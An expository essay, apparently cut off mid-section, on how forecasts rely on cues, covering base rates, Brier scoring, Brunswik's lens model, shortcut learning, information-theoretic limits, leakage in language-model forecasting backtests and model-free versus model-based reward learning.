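# Why every forecast uses cues: associative and model-based prediction as a continuum

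## What forecasts, cues, associations, models and shortcuts are

A forecast is a probability for an event whose outcome the forecaster has not observed, or behaviour that implies such a probability. Weather services publish their probabilities as figures. Animals, and often AI systems, act without stating any expectation, so an observer sees only the act. For example, a dog waits at the door before its owner comes home, or a program looks something up before anyone has asked for it. Anyone evaluating such a system has to ask whether it forecast the event it seemed to expect or reacted to a sign that usually goes with that event.

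Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, deliberately created a case of this kind. They trained language-model agents, programs that can search the web or run code while working on a question, on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions, and rewarded correct final answers. In one training run, a tag that looked like a web-index label appeared on every factual question and on no mathematical ones. They then added the tag to mathematics problems, where a web search is no help. On one set of school problems, the agent searched in 0.9% of cases without the tag and in 40.1% with it. The tag alone triggered the search on many of the tagged problems, even though a search looks like an expectation that the web holds something the answer needs. The agent had learned to search effectively on factual questions, so an evaluator who watched only those would have seen competent lookups.

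A forecaster needs signs to do better than repeating how often the event happens overall. A real forecast can therefore rely on signs, and a small example can introduce more useful distinctions than whether a forecast uses them.

### A barometer and a storm

In a harbour town, storms occur on 30% of days. A barometer in the harbour office reads low on 90% of storm days and on 20% of other days. Air pressure causes both the reading and the storm, and the reading itself does not affect the weather.

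The 30% is the base rate, which is how often the event happens before anyone takes a cue into account. The reading is a cue, meaning anything the forecaster observes that has a statistical relation to the event. Air pressure is a hidden state, an unobserved condition of the world that several cues can indicate (the barometer is one, and an aching knee might be another). Over 1,000 days the figures come out like this:

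| | Low reading | High reading | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| No storm | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| All days | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The forecast after a low reading is the share of low-reading days that bring a storm, which is 270/410, or 0.659. After a high reading, the forecast is 30/590, or 0.051.

The same calculation is often easier in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The base rate of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. To update on a cue, the forecaster multiplies these odds by the cue's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the cue if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event will not. For a low reading the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so the new odds are 0.43 × 4.5, about 1.93. Dividing 1.93 by 2.93 converts them back to a probability of 0.659. For a high reading the ratio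 is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which cuts the odds to an eighth and gives a probability of 0.051. The high reading is stronger evidence because it changes the odds by a factor of 8, compared with 4.5 for the low reading.

Some forecasters never state a probability, and their choices usually reveal only a range of probabilities. Suppose a skipper stays in port after low readings and sails after high ones, and that a day in port costs 40 while a storm at sea costs 100. These choices are consistent with any storm probability above 0.4 after low readings and any below 0.4 after high ones.

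A forecaster must not have observed the outcome, but the data given to a predictive model can reveal it. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict court outcomes, using 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. Researchers rarely get documents from before a hearing, so they work from judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. The models in this study received short case summaries, produced under instructions to omit the outcome. Even so, legal annotators marked about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims as containing language that revealed the result. A phrase such as "respondents failed to" is a cue in the statistical sense, but it appears in the text because of a decision already made, so a model that relies on it is closer to reading the result than to forecasting it.

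### Scoring a probability

A single day's weather cannot show that a storm forecast of 0.659 was wrong. Brier wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. What is now called the Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.659 scores (1 − 0.659)² = 0.116 on a day with a storm and 0.659² = 0.434 on a day without one.

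Averaged over all days, a forecaster who uses the barometer as above scores 0.121, and one who says 0.3 every day scores 0.21. A third, who says a storm is certain after every low reading and calm is certain after every high one, scores 0.17. This forecaster uses the same cue in the same direction as the first, but loses about half of its benefit through overconfidence.

The score also gives a forecaster no reason to shade its figures. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is

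p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part depends only on the weather. The second is zero only when q equals p, so a q above or below p makes the expected score worse.

### Brunswik's lens

Most real judgments draw on more than one cue, and the cues vary in quality. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described this with his lens model. In the model, the thing a person judges, such as tomorrow's storm, is "distal", meaning that it can't be observed directly. The cues, such as today's reading, are "proximal", or available here and now. They stand between the event and the person like a lens, spreading out from the event on one side and converging in a judgment on the other. The idea came first from Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, and Brunswik contributed the measurement (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*).

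Brunswik measured three things, all as correlations. A cue's ecological validity, or cue validity, is its correlation with the event. Cue utilization is the cue's correlation with the person's judgments. Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the event. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) collects passages in which Brunswik gives his standard for a well-adjusted judge, who should rely more on cues that are more valid. He did not expect even this judge to be perfect, because the cues themselves are undependable.

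In this harbour, the correlation between a low barometer reading and a storm is 0.65. In a town where storms occur on 5% of days, the correlation would drop to 0.36 and the forecast probability of a storm after a low reading would drop to 0.19, even if the likelihood ratio stayed at 4.5. Validity in Brunswik's sense describes a cue in a particular environment, so a forecaster who uses the old weight in a new place will make errors even though the instrument works as well as before.

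Later researchers turned the lens into an equation. They fit two linear models on the same cues, one that predicts the event and one that predicts the person's judgments, and then break achievement into parts. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, it reads

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²)).

- r_a is achievement.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment: how well the cues, optimally weighted, correlate with the event.
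- R_s is consistency: how well a fixed weighting of the cues reproduces the person's judgments. Someone who reaches different verdicts on identical cues scores low.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high when the person weights the cues much as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It picks up cues that the researcher missed, or cues that the person combines in some non-linear way.

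With the barometer as the only cue, R_e is 0.65. Any judge who weights it in the right direction has a G of 1, since there is only one weight. If the harbour master follows the reading with a consistency of 0.8 and has no other information, achievement is 1 × 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52.

Human judges do fairly well by this measure. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 259 task environments from 78 papers and found a mean achievement of 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and predictability at 0.79. Matching was lower where there were more than three cues, 0.71 against 0.88. Achievement varies widely between studies, though. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a table of earlier studies. In one, thirteen managers and sales staff predicted a magazine's advertising sales with a correlation of 0.75. In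 another, three pathologists rated Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and their ratings had a correlation of almost exactly zero with how long the patients lived.

The equation has two limitations when applied to an unfamiliar forecaster. First, correlation ignores the level of the numbers. A judge who says 0.9 after every low reading and 0.8 after every high one has the full achievement of 0.65 but a very poor Brier score of 0.48. Second, the method fits one set of weights to all of a person's judgments, so it cannot show the weights changing. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) raise this second problem in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*. In experiments where people learn to predict an outcome from several unreliable cues, beginners tend to use whichever cue stands out most and only later the ones that predict best, so an average over the whole session describes neither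 stage.

### Associations and causal models

High achievement also doesn't show how a judge makes predictions. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated how well predictions would match the event if each judge were replaced by a linear formula that applied that judge's own cue weights consistently. Such a formula contains a weight for each cue but no information about why the cue is related to the event. Even so, the formulas would reach a mean correlation of 0.64 with the event, compared with 0.55 for the judges.

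Two forecasters in the harbour town both give a storm a probability of 0.659 after a low reading and 0.051 after a high one. One uses an association, which is a learned link from a cue to an expectation or response that does not represent why the two go together. The other uses a causal model, which represents what produces what and can be used to work out the effect of a change. In this model, pressure affects the needle and the weather separately. The two forecasters get identical Brier scores on ordinary days, so we could not tell them apart by observing more of those days.

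They can give different forecasts when something in the arrangement changes. Suppose a child pushes the needle to "low" in full view of both. This is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. The needle now carries no information about pressure. A forecaster that reasons from the causal model, and has no other cue, goes back to 0.3, while the association still gives 0.659. Both forecasters must be able to see the push, because one that had no way of knowing about it would be right to forecast 0.659.

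A revaluation test changes a later part of a sequence the forecaster has learned and checks whether expectations at the start change without new experience there. Suppose a low barometer reading has always been followed by a storm, and a storm by a flooded cellar. On a dry day, the cellar's owner learns that a new pump will keep it dry in any storm. An owner who runs through the steps would stop expecting a flood at the next low reading. One who relies on a direct link between low readings and floods, learned over years, would still expect a flood, and that expectation would fade only after several storms in which the cellar stayed dry.

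A forecast is model-based when the forecaster computes it, at the moment of need, from a represented structure of steps or causes. A forecaster can have a causal model without using it. For example, a meteorologist who understands air pressure well may still glance at a barometer on the way out and take an umbrella from habit.

Two cues are conditionally independent given an event if, once the forecaster knows whether the event happened, one cue gives no further information about the other. Two barometers on the same wall are not conditionally independent given a storm. They respond to the same pressure, so even among storm days, when one reads low the other very probably does too. A forecaster that multiplied the odds by 4.5 for each low reading would count much the same evidence twice.

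### Shortcuts

The current technical sense of "shortcut" owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used the word to group a scattered set of machine-learning failures. In its simplest demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement but can only guess when the positions change, because it learned the positions and not the shapes. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach have the same fault. The problem is older than neural networks, and the paper also describes rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were actually smelling the paint, though this story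 rests on a colleague's recollection, not a published experiment.

Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts within a nested set of decision rules. Only some possible rules fit the training examples. Some of those also succeed on new examples from the same source, and fewer still succeed when the examples differ in some systematic way. Shortcuts are the rules that succeed on new examples from the same source but fail on systematically different ones. Which differences should count depends on what the tester intended the system to learn, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is subjective.

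There is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use, and they classify a barometer reading differently. Under the first, a shortcut is any feature whose correlation with the outcome is not causal, so the reading is always a shortcut, because the needle does not cause storms. Under the second, a shortcut is a feature that works on familiar data but fails when conditions shift, so the reading is a shortcut only where a shift breaks its tie to pressure. Under the third, a shortcut is a feature that small adversarial changes can disrupt, so the answer depends on how easily someone can nudge the needle. The causal definition seems too strict for forecasting, because almost every useful sign of a future event is, like the event itself, an effect of some earlier cause.

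A shortcut can be defined as a rule that keeps following a cue in relevant cases where the cue no longer indicates the event. A forecaster that gives a probability of 0.659 after watching the child push the needle is following a shortcut. Another forecaster that gives 0.659 on an ordinary low-reading day but 0.3 after the child's visit uses the same cue without following a shortcut, so the fault is in the rule rather than the cue.

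Showing that a model uses a cue therefore takes different evidence from showing that it follows a shortcut. Watson and colleagues collected some of each. They used a language model to pick out 200 three-word phrases that were likely to give away the tribunal's decision, 4% of those their prediction model could use. A classifier that saw only these phrases outperformed law PhD students working from the case summaries, so the phrases were enough to predict from. When the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the prediction model, its accuracy hardly fell, so it could also predict without them. It is less certain how well it could predict without any giveaways. A law professor who judged a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model on only 53%, so other telltale wording may well have stayed in the text.

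## Why a forecast without cues cannot beat the base rate

An evaluator who worries about shortcuts may demand a forecast that uses no cues, a demand that also comes up in research on animal minds. A forecaster can meet this demand by giving a 0.3 chance of a storm every day, but cannot meet it while predicting storms better than the base rate does. The argument for this has four premises.

- A forecast depends on what the forecaster has observed, what it learned earlier and chance, and on nothing else.
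- Chance, such as a coin toss or a random number inside a program, carries no information about the event.
- Working on observations and memories cannot give them information about the event that they lacked.
- A forecast with no information about the event cannot, on average, score better than the base rate.

If all four hold, a forecast that beats the base rate does so because of a cue that the forecaster observed, now or earlier. Remembering whether last night's sky was red can provide such a cue, because the answer differs from day to day. Knowing that storms come on 30% of days cannot help the forecaster tell which days will be stormy, because that figure is the same every morning.

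### Why processing adds no information

The premise about processing is a theorem, the data processing inequality. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = the average of log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ].

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent, as *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* notes before stating the inequality. Applied to forecasts, the inequality is

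I(forecast; event) ≤ I(observations; event).

A forecast cannot contain more information about the event than the observations it is based on, which include anything the forecaster remembers. The theorem requires only that someone who already knew all the observations would learn nothing more about the event from hearing the forecast.

The observations and forecast together give some total information about the event, which we can write as two sums. The total equals I(observations; event) plus whatever the forecast adds, which is nothing under the condition. It also equals I(forecast; event) plus whatever the observations add, which cannot be negative. I(forecast; event) therefore cannot exceed I(observations; event). *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, summarizes the result as "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

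Processing can easily lose information, though. A harbour master who writes down only "low" or "high" discards whatever the exact pressure would have added.

### What the barometer is worth

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a storm with a probability of 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.88 bits. A high barometer reading reduces the storm's uncertainty to 0.29 bits. A low reading raises it slightly, to 0.93 bits, because the probability of a storm is then 0.659, which is closer to an even chance than 0.3 is. The average uncertainty over all days is 0.55 bits once the barometer has been read, so the reading reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.33 bits.

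That figure is also a limit on performance. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) starts from a result in climate research that, under this score, the largest possible improvement on the base rate equals the mutual information between the event and the forecaster's cues. Someone who sees only the harbour barometer's two readings therefore cannot gain more than 0.33 bits a day, whatever method they use.

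The limit depends on how far ahead the forecast is. In one of Catt's examples, a monthly series with a yearly rhythm, the current value gives roughly 0.2 bits of information about next month and 0.7 bits about the same month next year, but less than 0.001 bits about the value six months ahead. A poor forecast at six months would therefore not be evidence that the forecaster lacks skill.

The Brier score shows the same result in more familiar units. The barometer lowers the expected score from 0.21 to 0.121, an improvement of 0.089. Suppose the harbour master replaces it with a lottery wheel that lands on "0.659" on 41% of days and "0.051" on the rest. The town hears the two figures as often as before, but they are now unrelated to the pressure. The expected score rises to 0.299, which is 0.089 worse than always saying 0.3. The barometer's whole improvement therefore came from matching the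 figures to the right days, which the harbour master could do only with the reading.

No forecast that is independent of the event, including the wheel's, can beat the base rate on average. The probability of the event is the base rate whatever figure the forecaster states, so stating any other figure makes the expected score worse. Such a forecast may still do better over a week by chance. Even stating the base rate requires some earlier observation. A newcomer who has not seen the harbour's records and says 0.5 every day will score 0.25.

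Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, does not measure this gain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is less well calibrated on this conclave, but it is more useful and has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

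### Why cues exist at all

The inequality does not explain how an observation made today can carry information about a future event. The usual explanation is causal, and its classic statement is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle (1956). According to the principle, if two events occur together more often than they would if they were independent, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. The first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) is a barometer and a storm.

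A storm cannot cause a forecast that came before it, unless causes can work backwards in time. So if a forecast correlates with a later storm and does not influence it, the two must share an earlier cause. In the harbour that cause is the air pressure, and the cue, the needle's position, is an effect of it. In other cases the cue is itself the shared cause, as when someone sees a lit fuse and expects a bang.

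Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is bad on 10% of occasions. Each actor has a 0.8 chance of falling ill when the food is bad and a 0.1 chance otherwise, which makes 0.17 overall. The probability that both are ill is 0.073, far above the 0.029 expected if the illnesses were independent. A manager who hears that the leading man is ill should therefore raise the probability that the leading lady is ill from 0.17 to 0.43, although neither actor infects the other. If the manager already knew whether the food was bad, the news about the leading man would not change the probability for the leading lady. Reichenbach called this "screening off", meaning that the two illnesses are conditionally independent given their common cause.

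The principle is less secure than the inequality because it has possible counterexamples. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high sea levels tend to have high bread prices, yet there is no reason to suspect a common cause. Defenders reply that successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, so this is not a correlation in the sense the principle requires. Another supposed counterexample is a 2 kg brick that breaks in two at random, so that nothing before the break determines either piece's weight. If one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg, but no earlier event screens off one weight from the other. Entangled particles in quantum physics raise a similar difficulty.

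The forecast in each of these cases still uses a cue. The price of bread indicates roughly what year it is, and the weight of the first piece of brick indicates the weight of the second. The cases show only that a cue and the event it predicts need not share a common cause that screens one off from the other.

### Inherited clocks, eclipses and weather models

Some animals seem to anticipate events that they have had no chance to learn about. Helm and Liedvogel (2024), in *Avian migration clocks in a changing world*, review experiments on hand-raised warblers that had never migrated. The caged birds became restless at night at about the time wild birds of their species were migrating, and the restlessness recurred even when the experimenters kept daylength constant. These birds had not observed or learned that the season had come, which counts against the premise that a forecast draws only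 on observation, earlier learning and chance.

A forecaster can inherit information as well as learn it, so the premise should say "learned or inherited" instead of "learned earlier". The argument still holds with this change. Crossbreeding experiments with blackcaps produced offspring whose migratory timing and direction lay between those of the parent populations, and selective breeding changed how restless the birds were. This inheritance reflects past seasons, because birds that left at a good time were more likely to survive and breed.

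The inherited information also becomes less accurate without cues. Under constant conditions, the warblers' restlessness drifted away from the calendar year. Daily body clocks also drift when light, temperature and feeding give no signal of the time. According to *Life in a dark biosphere*, their free-running period is minutes to hours longer or shorter than the period they followed before. A clock that ran half an hour long each day would be twelve hours late after 24 days, so it would still predict dawn at regular intervals, but the predicted time would fall at dusk.

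Processing alone cannot predict an eclipse. An astronomer can calculate the date without looking at the sky, but the calculation starts from measured positions and motions of the sun and moon, and it uses laws that people inferred from earlier observations. Schurz (2014) argues in *Cognitive success* that deduction is almost useless in empirical matters without general premises that rest on induction from past cases. An astronomer who started from invented positions could calculate just as carefully and would get the wrong date.

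The objection is still partly right, because calculation can improve a forecast a great deal, up to the limit that the observations set. If a clerk and an astronomer have the same table of positions, the inequality sets the same limit for both, but only the astronomer can get near it. Schurz notes that a proof can give someone a belief they did not have when they first understood the axioms, for example that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mutual information does not measure this gain because it does not include the effort needed to extract an answer.

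Numerical weather prediction works the same way on a larger scale. A weather service measures the present state of the atmosphere and uses these measurements as cues to compute later states from physical equations. If the service ran the same equations from an invented starting state, the model might produce realistic weather for the region, but it wouldn't help predict tomorrow's weather. The service also uses past weather when it turns its results into a probability. On Reichenbach's reading, which Schurz adopts, a 3/4 chance of rain tomorrow means that rain follows similar weather patterns on three days out of four.

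### Clairvoyance

A reliable clairvoyant would seem to need no inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes one named Norman, whom the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined in 1980. Norman's clairvoyance is perfectly reliable, but he has no evidence that he possesses it. One day it gives him the bare belief that the President is in New York City. BonJour meant the case as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Norman's belief is about the present, but we can easily imagine a counterpart with equally reliable beliefs about next week's storms.

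The story leaves open how the faculty works. In a later version, quoted in Nagel's *Knowledge and Reliability* (2012), BonJour allows that the clairvoyant's beliefs may come from a causal process that scientists have not yet discovered. If so, there is a cue that nobody has identified. Similarly, in an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a thermometer in Mr. Truetemp's scalp without his knowledge, and accurate thoughts about the temperature keep occurring to him. He would sincerely deny having consulted anything. A forecaster's report that it used no cue is therefore weak evidence that it used none.

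If there is no such process and next week's storm causes the belief, then causes can work backwards, and the storm is the forecaster's source of information. If hunches and storms go together with no explanation, that would violate Reichenbach's principle but not the inequality. The hunch would itself be a cue, and the clairvoyant could use it as the harbour master uses the needle.

Experimenters can design a test that rules out ordinary cues. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, repeated a 2011 experiment in which the psychologist Daryl Bem had reported signs of precognition. Participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side at random only after each guess. A panel of 15 proponents and 14 opponents of Bem's interpretation had agreed on the method. Participants guessed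 correctly 53.07% of the time in Bem's experiment and 49.89% of the time in the replication, where chance would give 50%.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a harbour official tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to announce that the ferry will be full or that it will not. When people hear that it will be full, they hurry to get a place, and the ferry fills on 80% of those days. It fills on 20% of the other days. If the official gives matching probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the forecasts get a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. Always forecasting the base rate of 0.5 scores 0.25, so the official beats the base rate without knowing anything about that day's passengers.

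This objection refutes the premise that chance carries no information about the event. The coin carries information here because the announcement passes its result on to the passengers. It becomes a cue once it has landed and the official has seen it. The original argument holds only for events that the forecast does not influence. Real beliefs can influence the events they predict. Schurz cites sleeping pills, where belief in the pill accounts for more than half of its success.

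An evaluator can test for this effect by keeping the forecast secret. If the official wrote the figures down without announcing them, and the ferry still filled on half of all days, the expected score would be 0.34. The official had influenced the outcome by announcing the figures and had not foreseen it, so the exception does not support the demand for foresight without cues.

### Hidden cues in tests of language models

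The cleanest way to test a language model's forecasts is to ask about events whose outcomes aren't yet known and wait, which can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtests. They choose a past date, try to limit the model to what people knew by then, and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. Paleka and colleagues show that many cues to the outcome remain.

A question's presence in a test can itself be a cue. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was already no. A model given the test date can deduce this without any information about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be deduced this way.

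A question's wording can also reveal the answer, especially when researchers generate the questions from later news reports. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened. To measure the effect, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this type and gave it no documents. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting platforms, where guessing gives 50%, the same method reached only 55% and 59%.

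In a backtest, information from after the cutoff date can also reach a model through search, even when the search engine is set to return only earlier pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked nearly 39,000 pages that Google returned under such a filter for 393 questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date. In one case, a 2016 article about North Korea carried a link to news of a missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question. A page can also reveal that something didn't happen. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about war by 2024.

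El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions for which the search had turned up the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.244 with no documents, 0.242 with clean documents and 0.108 with pages that contained strong or direct leaks. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, so nearly all of the model's average advantage over that baseline came from the leaks. The median score with clean documents was 0.102, much better than the average, so the model did well on many questions and very badly on some. The same model classified which pages leaked, so it may have made the same errors about some pages when classifying them and when forecasting.

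The order of search results can hint at later events even after every page with later information is removed. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, because the search engine had learned the connection after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Before then, the date had no strong political meaning. The model may also have learned the outcome in training. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling it to ignore what it learned after the cutoff does not work, because language models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge are too recent.

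In most of these cases, the event happened first and then influenced the page, the question or the model, whereas a forecast relies on cues from before the event. Evaluators are right to remove such leaks, and they can do so by asking about events that are still undecided. Forecasters would still have ordinary cues, including published forecasts. If a test removed those cues too, it would resemble the guessing game with the curtains, where nobody could expect to beat chance.

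We therefore cannot require a real forecast to avoid cues, but it may still use them in unsound ways. A model that copies the odds from a betting market uses information that was available before the event, and it may score well without being able to forecast anything the market has no odds for. The small model trained on news-based questions had learned a cue from how researchers wrote them, which would be useless on questions written before anyone knew the answer.

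## Forecasters between stored association and full simulation

Every forecast that beats the base rate uses cues, but forecasters differ in how they get from the cue to the expectation. An association links the two directly, while a full simulation works through every step in between. Researchers studying how animals and people learn to expect rewards have described several intermediate methods, and experimenters have tested whether people use them.

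The research began with rats in mazes. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theories held that a rat learns connections between stimuli and responses. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that it learns a map of the maze. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes one of the experiments from this dispute. Rats that had explored a maze with no food in it later learned the route to food faster than rats new to the maze, so they had apparently learned the layout without any reward.

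Later experimenters trained animals to press a lever for food, made the food unpalatable, and then counted presses while the lever delivered nothing. An animal that expects that food from the lever should press less straight away. Moderately trained animals did, but animals with long training often kept pressing. Dolan and Dayan call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual, and describe them as "the two ends of what is likely to be a spectrum".

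### Three ways to expect a reward

An example game has six states, each a distinct situation such as a room in a maze. State 1 always leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which holds a reward of 10. State 2 always leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which holds a reward of 1. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward a player can expect from there onward, so state 1 is worth 10 and state 2 is worth 1. Many models multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Here γ is 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's value.

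Model-free learning stores one value for each state and nothing about what comes next. Its best-known form is temporal-difference learning, which corrects the value of a state s whenever the learner moves from it to a next state s′. In a game without choices, the rule that Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) give in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* comes to

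δ = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

R(s) is the reward in state s. The prediction error δ is the reward plus the stored value of the next state, minus the old value of the current state. The learning rate α is the fraction of this error that the learner adds to the old value. If all values start at zero and α is 0.5, the first run through states 1, 3 and 5 changes only V(5), which rises to 5. V(3) first changes on the second run, and V(1) on the third. The effect of a reward therefore spreads back one state per run, and it reaches V(1) only if the learner passes through state 1 again.

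The successor representation stores the rewards R(s) and, separately, a table M. Each entry M(s,s′) is the number of times the learner expects to visit s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted:

M(s,s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ].

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the learner is in s′ at step t, and 0 otherwise. To value a state, the learner multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward in that state and adds up the results:

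V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′).

For state 1, the entries for states 1, 3 and 5 are 1 and the others are 0, so V(1) = 0 + 0 + 10 = 10. No state repeats within a run of this game and there is no discounting, so M(1,5) is itself a forecast, equal to the probability of reaching state 5 from state 1. But the row for state 1 does not show that the path to state 5 goes through state 3.

A learner can fill in the table with the same kind of rule as before, by moving the row for s towards the row for the next state plus one visit to s. Researchers have often assumed that people do this one step at a time. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) point out that hardly anyone had compared this assumption with alternatives, such as rules that update several earlier states at once.

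Model-based planning stores only single steps. T(s,s′) is the probability that s′ comes immediately after s, and the planner combines these steps with the rewards when it needs a value:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,s′)V(s′).

The planner computes the V(s′) on the right in the same way, from the next step, and so on until the game ends, instead of looking up a stored number. For state 1 this gives 0 + 0 + 10 again. In a game with choices, the planner assumes the best available action at each point.

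A table of steps is not necessarily a causal model. A planner in the harbour town could record that storms follow low barometer readings without recording that air pressure causes both. It would then forecast a storm after watching the child push the needle, however carefully it worked through its steps.

### Changing the rewards or changing the steps

All three methods give the same values in the original game, but revaluation tests, which come in two forms, can distinguish them. Reward revaluation changes what the later states are worth, and transition revaluation changes which state follows which. In both, the learner experiences the change only from the middle of the game onward and doesn't return to the start before the test.

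Suppose states 5 and 6 swap rewards, so that state 5 now holds 1 and state 6 holds 10. State 1 is now worth 1 and state 2 is worth 10. The learner then plays several rounds starting in state 3 or state 4. A model-free learner corrects its values for states 3 to 6, but V(1) stays at 10 and V(2) at 1 because the learner has not moved out of either state since the swap. A learner with a successor representation updates R(5) and R(6), then calculates V(1) = 1 × 1 = 1 and V(2) = 1 × 10 = 10, which are correct. The planner also gets both right.

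In another case, the rewards stay as they were and the second steps swap, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. The correct values for the two starting states are again 1 and 10. The model-free learner makes the same mistake as before, and this time the successor representation fails too. Its rows for states 3 and 4 are now correct, but the row for state 1 still has a 1 under state 5, so V(1) is still 10. This learner expects 10 in state 1 and only 1 when it arrives in state 3, although nothing else can happen in between. The planner has replaced the step from 3 to 5 with one from 3 to 6, so it can follow the new path from state 1 without having travelled it.

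The table gives the values of state 1 and state 2, in that order.

| | Rewards swapped | Second steps swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| Model-free | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Planning | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

The cellar owner who still expects a flood after getting a pump could be relying on a successor representation. Such an owner would nevertheless stop worrying about low readings as soon as the wine was carried upstairs, because a flood would then be harmless.

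The table M also depends on where the learner has tended to go, so states it avoided have entries near zero even if they are easy to reach. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, use this to explain an old puzzle about rats. In one experiment, rats whose unrewarded visits to a maze always ended at the future food site later learned faster than rats that had explored for just as long but left the maze from anywhere. In another, rats that had got used to a platform in the wrong part of a pool were at first slower to find the right place than rats that had never been in the pool.

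The researchers simulated agents with successor representations in a grid of 100 squares and in a maze like Tolman's. Each agent had 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. Agents whose exploration had led towards the future reward learned the task faster than agents that had explored at random, towards the wrong place or not at all. The simulations show that a successor representation could produce the rats' pattern, but not that the rats had one.

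### What people do after each change

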